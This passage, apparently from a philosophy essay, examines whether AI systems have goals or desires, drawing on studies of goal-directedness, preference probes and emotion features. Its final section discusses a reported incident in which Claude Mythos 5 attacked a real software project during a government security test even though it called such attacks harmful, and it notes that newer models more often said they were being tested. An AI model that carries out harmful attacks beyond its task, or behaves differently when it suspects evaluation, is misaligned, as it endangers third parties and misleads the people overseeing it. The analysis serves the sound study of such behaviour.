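We might also ask whether a system is pursuing any goal at all. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned Dennett's intentional stance into a calculation that compares two ways of explaining behaviour. A *device* responds to its inputs by a rule, and an *agent* chooses actions to achieve a goal. They tested the idea on an object moving through a grid of walls and coloured balloons:

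1. List the possible devices. Here, each one chooses its next move from its last move and the contents of the cell in front of it. "If there is a wall ahead, turn right" is part of one such rule.
2. List the possible agents. Each one wants to reach one of four balloons and takes a shortest route, apart from occasional wrong moves.
3. Calculate how probable the observed path would be if a device had produced it, averaging over all the devices. Then do the same for the agents.
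4. Treat the two explanations as equally likely beforehand. The probability that the object is an agent is then the agents' figure divided by the sum of both figures.

In one test, the object went straight to the magenta balloon. That path had a probability of about 13 in a billion under the device explanation and about 12,000 in a billion under the agent explanation. The probability that the object was an agent was therefore 12,000 / (12,000 + 13), or about 0.999. When the object ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation was hundreds of millions of times more likely. An object that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away still counted as an agent, because no simple rule explained its path as well as the agent explanation did.

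The result depends on the observer's lists and starting probabilities, which is why Orseau and colleagues call their definition of agency relative. They agree with Dennett that a thermostat is a borderline case, because the rule "if it's too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting". It is easier to describe the network that chooses AlphaGo's moves as wanting to win than to list its huge number of weights.

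Langosco and colleagues built this test into their definition of goal misgeneralisation. An agent misgeneralises if it earns little reward in a new setting but the agent hypotheses still explain its behaviour better than the device hypotheses. In a small grid world, the test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when it kept going to the place where the goal used to be. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when it started from a new position.

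But the test cannot show whether the first of these policies had a different goal or a false belief. In both sets of experiments, the hypothetical agents know where everything is and make mistakes only at random. An agent that wanted to reach the moved goal but believed it was still in the old place would follow the same path as one that wanted to reach the old place.

### How goal-directed, and towards what?

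MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also start from Dennett. They measure how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random. In their example, a mouse can go left or right, cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction that assumes the mouse wants cheese gives that direction a probability of 0.8, so the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. For a random guess, the figure is ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score for cheese is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69.

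We can apply the same measure to a miniature version of CoinRun. Suppose a mouse always goes right. If the cheese is always on the right, the mouse scores 0.69 for getting cheese and 0.69 for going right. If the cheese is equally likely to be on either side, its score for getting cheese falls to 0 while its score for going right stays at 0.69, so we can tell the two goals apart even though the mouse hasn't changed. Oddly, a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 for getting cheese, because its behaviour is just as predictable.

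A system may also fail at a task because it lacks the ability, not because it lacks the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tries to separate these by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of abilities − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build a tower of blocks. Random moves would produce a tower 2 blocks high, a model with its abilities could build one 10 blocks high, and it builds one 6 blocks high. Its score is (6 − 2) / (10 − 2) = 0.5. On this measure, having a goal means being disposed to use one's abilities to pursue it. But the experimenter supplies the goal, so the score does not show what else the model might have been pursuing.

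Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no such measure reveals an objective property of a system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and argue that a score only measures how well a particular model of the mouse fits its behaviour. They also argue that a goal need not be entirely inside the system. A mouse might be looking for cheese while aware only that it is looking for something yellow. By the same reasoning, the CoinRun agent could be pursuing the coin even though it registers little more than which direction is rightward.

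Some researchers doubt that looking inside a system will settle the matter either. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks. Other networks, given the weights, did no better than chance at identifying which task each had learned. This shows how hard it is to infer a goal from weights alone, but researchers can also study a network's activity while it runs.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues did this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), using a language model that moved through mazes written out as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. Based on behaviour alone, this could be a weak desire for keys or confusion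 about the maze.

The researchers also trained simple programs, called probes, to read information from the model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the model's position and the goal's, and the model's moves broadly fitted that map. This approach assumes that having a goal involves internal representations. It could help to separate mistakes from different goals, because we can compare a move with what the system represents as well as with the real maze. If a probe showed that the CoinRun agent represented the coin as being at the wall, we would have more reason to call its behaviour a mistake. But we would still need to show that the agent used this information, since a probe can read information that plays no part in choosing a move.

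None of these measures depends on how the system acquired its behaviour. The measures based only on behaviour would give DQN and its mimic the same score, although Butlin thinks only DQN has a goal.

### Wanting as reliable steering

*Learning to Want*, part of the online resources for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, by reliably steering the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change. By this definition, an AI can want something whether or not it has anything like human desires or feelings.

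This usage suits the book's concern with danger. If a machine keeps finding ways round our attempts to stop it, we have a problem whether or not it feels anything. The usage also depends only on what the machine does, so we can apply it without first settling any dispute about representation.

But it does not show how to describe a machine's goal when several outcomes occur together, which is the problem CoinRun raises. During training, the agent reliably steered towards the coin, the wall and the reward. To decide which of these was its goal, we have to say what the agent would do if they no longer occurred together, and the answer may differ from one test to the next.

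It also ties wanting to success, but a treasure hunter with a bad map wants treasure without reliably steering towards any. And it leaves out how the steering works. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* treats desires as real parts of an agent's thinking, not as a way of describing behaviour, so an agent can have conflicting desires even when only one of them affects what it does.

A system can steer reliably towards an outcome without representing it as good. Quinn gives the example of a man who turns on any radio he finds switched off, though he sees nothing good in its being on.

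## Do language models evaluate anything?

Unlike Quinn's man, a language model can easily write a paragraph on what is good about a radio being on. But models learned to produce value judgements from text by people who value things, so the words alone don't show whether anything inside the model evaluates.

### Can a text predictor be an agent?

Developers build a chatbot in two stages, as Millière and Buckner explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). In pretraining, a network adjusts its weights to predict the next word, or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. In posttraining, developers train it on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its replies, to make it more helpful, honest and harmless.

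On the instrumental view that Butlin set out in 2022, pretraining alone does not produce an agent. The network's predictions have no effect on the text it receives next, so it can't learn to choose one word for the sake of a later one.

This is easy to miss because people use the network differently from how they train it. When it writes a paragraph, each word becomes part of its next input, but it has never learned to take advantage of this. Some translation programs compare several whole sentences before producing one. Butlin doesn't count that as agency either, because the program selects the most likely sentence rather than the one with the best effects.

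He did describe how a text predictor could become part of an agent. A network trained on human dialogue might be good at predicting how someone will respond to a remark. If a chatbot could also evaluate the ways a conversation might go, it could choose its remarks for their effects.

### Training on whole tasks

Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. Suppose a model has to repair a program and gets a reward only if the program works at the end. Running the broken program brings no reward, but it produces an error message that makes a successful repair more likely. Training can therefore strengthen the model's tendency to run the program first because doing so helps it get the reward later. By Butlin's 2022 criterion, a model trained this way is an agent.

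However, much of what the model does comes from pretraining, which resembles the training of the mimic that learned DQN's moves from an answer sheet. People often write things for their effects, but pretraining only required the network to match their words. Since Butlin allows that agency comes in degrees, a model might be an agent when it repairs a program, but much less of one when it consoles someone in phrases it learned from novels.

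According to the teaching slides *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, Butlin's later paper *The agency in language agents* treats a chatbot with only pretraining as a borderline case, because it may or may not learn systematically from what happens earlier in a conversation. Chatbots that have also learned from human ratings qualify, although the ratings usually reward single replies rather than whole conversations. The clearest case is Reflexion, a program that evaluates its own attempts at a task and uses the results in later attempts.

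### Thinking in English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* that some of these systems have beliefs and desires. They focus on *language agents*, which combine a language model with software for storing memories, planning and acting. Their main example comes from Park and colleagues (2023), whose agents live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a file of English sentences about what it has observed and what it wants. The software gives the relevant sentences to the language model and prompts it for a plan. One agent started with the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in its plan.

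On Fodor's theory, beliefs and desires are internal states that have content, cause behaviour and interact roughly as people ordinarily assume they do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think the sentences in the file meet these conditions, and that the agent's language of thought is therefore English. They argue that the agent also has beliefs and desires on Stalnaker's and Dennett's theories, whose conditions are weaker. But theories that define desire by conscious pleasure would rule out desires in an agent that wasn't conscious.

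The argument assumes that the sentences mean to the agent what they mean to us. One critic imagined software that stores the opposite of each task and reverses it again before the agent uses it. The agent would behave as before, but the task stored in its file would be to prevent the party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that a sentence's role depends on how the language model processes it, but then we have to find out what happens inside the model.

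*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* concludes that language models represent the world, but leaves open whether their dispositions to act are stable enough to count as beliefs and desires. In one study it reviews, a model learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or shown a board. Researchers could then use probes to tell from the model's internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. But a model can represent a square as black without representing anything as good, so this result doesn't show that language models evaluate anything.

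### Is a stored goal a desire?

Butlin agrees that the party planner is an agent and represents its goal, but according to the slides, he denies that this is enough for desire. Quinn's man also has a state that combines with his beliefs to produce action, and this state has no connection with anything else he cares about.

Butlin therefore adds two conditions. The first is that the state must play a part in practical reasoning, which succeeds only if it selects actions that serve the agent's objectives. Pretraining rewarded the language model for predicting words, so it is an open question whether the model has also acquired the function of reasoning about what to do.

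The second condition is that the agent acquires and revises its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. For example, someone who wants to be a musician but hates practising will get frustrated, and one of these attitudes may eventually change. Shea similarly argues in *Representation and Agency* that agents characteristically have mechanisms for making their representations cohere. On Butlin's account, the party planner fails this condition because its designers fixed its goals and it reflects only on its memories. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say the same agents draw conclusions about their own values and have goals that can change, so part of their disagreement with Butlin is about what the software does.

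Many philosophers who think that satisfying desires makes a life go better count only "genuine" desires, so as to exclude compulsions. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* argues that several existing accounts of this distinction give the wrong results, and it proposes two theories that do better. On both theories, AI systems can have genuine desires if they can have desires at all, but this doesn't show that any AI system has desires.

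Butlin's PhilPeople summary of his chapter *Desire in AI* suggests that AI can also help us test theories of desire. The party planner seems to meet Stalnaker's condition, so anyone who denies that it wants a party needs a more demanding theory than his.

### Arguments that explain the mind away

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common arguments against attributing minds to language models. One is that models often fail when someone changes a task slightly, so their successes can't be due to the ability they seem to have. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that such failures can have other causes. Models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry" because they receive words in chunks, such as "str", "aw" and "berry". This is more like a problem with eyesight than with counting. People also make predictable mistakes. Many answer "two" when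 asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, although the Ark was Noah's.

The other argument is that a model's training explains its behaviour without appeal to mental states. Millière and Buckner call one version the *redescription fallacy*. People commit it when they reason that, because pretraining rewarded a model for predicting words, predicting words is all the model does. They ignore posttraining, and they confuse what shaped a system with what the system does.

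Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that ordinary ways of talking give us some reason to attribute beliefs and desires to language models, although other evidence could outweigh it. They are more cautious about consciousness. Their conclusion gives less support to the claim that language models evaluate anything. A model trained on human text would probably write "cruelty is wrong" whether or not any of its states evaluated cruelty. This training doesn't rule out such a state, but it makes the sentence weak evidence for one.

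### Choices that fit a single scale

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked at models' choices instead. They offered a model many pairs of options, recorded which it chose, and found the set of numbers, called utilities, that best fit the choices. Suppose a model chooses A over B 84% of the time, and B over C equally often. If we count the difference in utility that produces this percentage as one unit, a simple version of the method puts A two units above C and predicts that the model will choose A over C about 98% of the time. If it does, one scale fits all three choices.

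*Do LLMs Have Desires?* applied this method to seven recent models and found consistent preferences in all of them. The models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, and elephants to cockroaches. They also valued people from sub-Saharan Africa much more highly than people from Western Europe, which presumably no developer intended.

These results show a disposition to choose consistently, which a model could have without containing a value variable.

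### Do models work harder for what they prefer?

Rats press a lever less for food that they have come to dislike. *Do LLMs Have Desires?* describes a similar test of whether language models try harder for outcomes they prefer. In one task, a model wrote an essay on bicycle lanes for a competition. The prompt said that if the essay won, a sponsor would pay for a project to save 60 giant pandas. Other prompts offered outcomes that the model had ranked low. A panel of three language models compared the essays without knowing which outcome was at stake. The test also used three other kinds of writing task, including translation.

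None of the seven models wrote reliably better on any of the four tasks when an outcome it preferred was at stake. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 human lives produced no improvement over a prompt with nothing at stake. Telling the models to try harder improved their writing on all four tasks, so they could have done better. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) concludes that the preferences found by paired choices are not desires that motivate models the way similar preferences motivate animals.

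A model might have doubted that its essay would really save any pandas, but the researchers reply that the models' written reasoning rarely showed such suspicion. They also found that models wrote worse overall when a similar prompt offered a very harmful outcome, such as funding research on biological weapons. So outcomes described in the prompt could affect the quality of the writing.

The experiment is good evidence that these preferences don't control how hard a model tries. It is weaker evidence that models don't evaluate the outcomes, because an evaluation can affect some kinds of behaviour and not others. For example, a conscientious surgeon may care much more about one patient than another and still operate equally well on both.

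### A preference inside the model

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Oscar Gilg and colleagues, including Butlin, looked for an internal state behind a model's choices. They had two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and calculated a utility for each task from these choices. An earlier post about this research, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, reported that the model tested strongly preferred maths and fiction and strongly avoided harmful requests.

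The researchers then trained a probe to predict a task's utility from the model's internal activity after the model had read only that task. On new tasks, the correlation between predicted and actual utilities was about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen, where 1 would be perfect. It was still 0.83 and 0.87 on topics excluded from the probe's training. The researchers call the pattern of activity that the probe relies on the *preference vector*.

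The probe might just have learned that models usually like maths and dislike harmful requests. To test this, the researchers told Gemma to play an evil character. When Gemma played its usual helpful role, harmless responses scored 4.52 points higher than harmful ones on the preference vector. When it played the evil character, harmful responses scored 1.15 points higher. A similar probe on a separate program that encodes the meaning of text still scored the harmless responses higher. So the preference vector seems to track what the model favours in its current role, not just what a task is about.

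The researchers also changed Gemma's activity directly while it was choosing between two tasks. They added the preference vector to its activity for one task and subtracted it for the other. Gemma chose the task with the added vector about 99% of the time. Adding a random pattern of the same size had no effect.

This is the best evidence so far that a language model has a value variable. The state varies with the model's preferences and influences its choices. It is also present when the model reads a single task with no alternative, so it is less likely to be just a command to pick one of two options. But the evidence that it influences choices comes only from Gemma. The same kind of intervention had no comparable effect on Qwen, where the vector may carry information about preferences without controlling choices.

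True statements also score higher than false ones on the vector, so it may represent something broader than how good a task is, such as how acceptable a response is. Butlin's slides mention effects on both choosing tasks and detecting errors. These effects would be evidence of evaluative content only if something's being good explained both.

### Whose preferences are they?

A language model can play many characters, or *personas*, and the helpful assistant is only its default. Gilg and colleagues found that personas partly share a way of representing preferences. A probe trained on the assistant's choices predicted an evil character's preferences to some extent, with a correlation of 0.24, even though the two characters' preferences had a slight negative correlation of −0.15. But almost nothing carried over between the ordinary Qwen assistant and a version that researchers had trained to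 be sadistic.

In his 2026 talk, Butlin says that the preference vector appears to come more from modelling personas than from reinforcement learning. If so, the vector may not have evaluative content according to teleosemantic theories. A model needs to keep track of what a character likes to predict what the character will say next. A state that training preserved for this purpose would represent something like "this character favours this task". That representation would be inaccurate if the character didn't favour the task, whether or not the task was good. Similarly, a novelist can represent a villain as enjoying cruelty without finding anything good in it.

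Unlike a novelist imagining a villain, a language model in the role of an assistant does what it predicts the character would do, so its representation of the character's preference controls a real choice. Reinforcement learning on whole tasks might then preserve that representation because it leads to successful actions, which could give it a second function besides prediction. The experiments with prompts don't show whether this has happened, because they don't show how training changed the model.

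Another possibility is that the persona evaluates things and the model doesn't. Gilg and colleagues suggest that personas are more likely than models to have lives that can go well or badly, because this seems to require broadly consistent preferences. On that view, one set of weights could support both an assistant who finds harm bad and a villain who finds it good.

### Emotion concepts and forecasts of reward

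Researchers at Anthropic, led by Nicholas Sofroniew, reported in 2026 finding 171 patterns of activity for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they identified by comparing the model's activity across stories about different emotions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) explains that these patterns, for states such as curiosity and desperation, vary with how positive or negative the conversation is and affect what Claude writes. The researchers call them "functional emotions" and don't claim that Claude feels anything.

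The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the patterns count as emotions. Fear changes what animals attend to, how quickly they decide and what they are motivated to do. Claude's patterns change its output without reorganising its processing in this way.

The Anthropic study is better evidence that a model has concepts than that it evaluates anything. A state that represents desperation can help a model write about a desperate character without representing anything as bad. The study found concepts of emotions, and a model could have a concept of desperation without applying the concept *good* to anything.

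*Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a small set of "value neurons" that carry information about expected reward, and "dopamine neurons" that carry information about errors in that expectation. The value neurons can also be used to estimate a model's confidence, so they may forecast how likely an answer is to succeed. That would make them similar to value estimates in reinforcement learning. But a model could predict success without regarding it as good, just as a student can be confident of passing an exam without thinking that passing is good.

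### Calling an attack harmful and carrying it out

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a security test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute says no harm resulted. It later replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), it reports that, when asked separately, the model often said such an attack would be harmful. But telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not make it attack less often.

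On Stalnaker's account, whether the model has a desire depends on how it acts given its beliefs. If it strongly desired not to harm real people, being told that the target was real should have made it less likely to attack, provided it believed what it was told. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. They may care more about harm, or they may be less likely to believe that the situation is real.

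The model's answers are behaviour too. On a fuller dispositional account, which also covers what a system says and notices, the model could count as a mixed case. It is disposed to call the attack harmful, as someone who cares about the victim would, but it lacks the more important disposition to hold back.

Applying a teleosemantic account requires knowing which state produced the answer and whether that state also helped choose the attack. Training may have preserved one state because it led to correct answers about harm, and another because it led to completed tasks. The process that chose the attack may not have used the first state, in which case the model could represent the harm without this affecting what it did. Or it may have used that state but given more weight to finishing the task. The attack rate alone doesn't show which happened.

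On accounts that require a value judgement, the model could still have made one even though it acted against what it said. People judge that smoking is harmful and smoke anyway. Watson would say that what they value differs from what moves them. But a smoker can have the craving and the judgement at the same time, whereas the model gave its answer separately and may have judged nothing during the attack. Calling something "harmful" also doesn't mean judging it "not worth doing", since a surgeon may decide that a harmful treatment is justified.

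Scanlon's account raises a harder problem for the claim that the model values people's safety. To value it, the model would have to treat the risk to a real person as a reason not to attack. It could state that reason when asked, but telling it that the person was real did not change how often it attacked.

Gilg's experiments suggest that the model's evaluation might instead change with its role. The model might represent the attack as bad when it answers a question as a helpful assistant, but as good when it is carrying out a hacking task. If researchers could find a preference vector in Claude, they could compare the vector's score for the attack in both situations. A low score during the attack would suggest that something else had overridden the evaluation, while a high score would suggest that the evaluation itself had changed.
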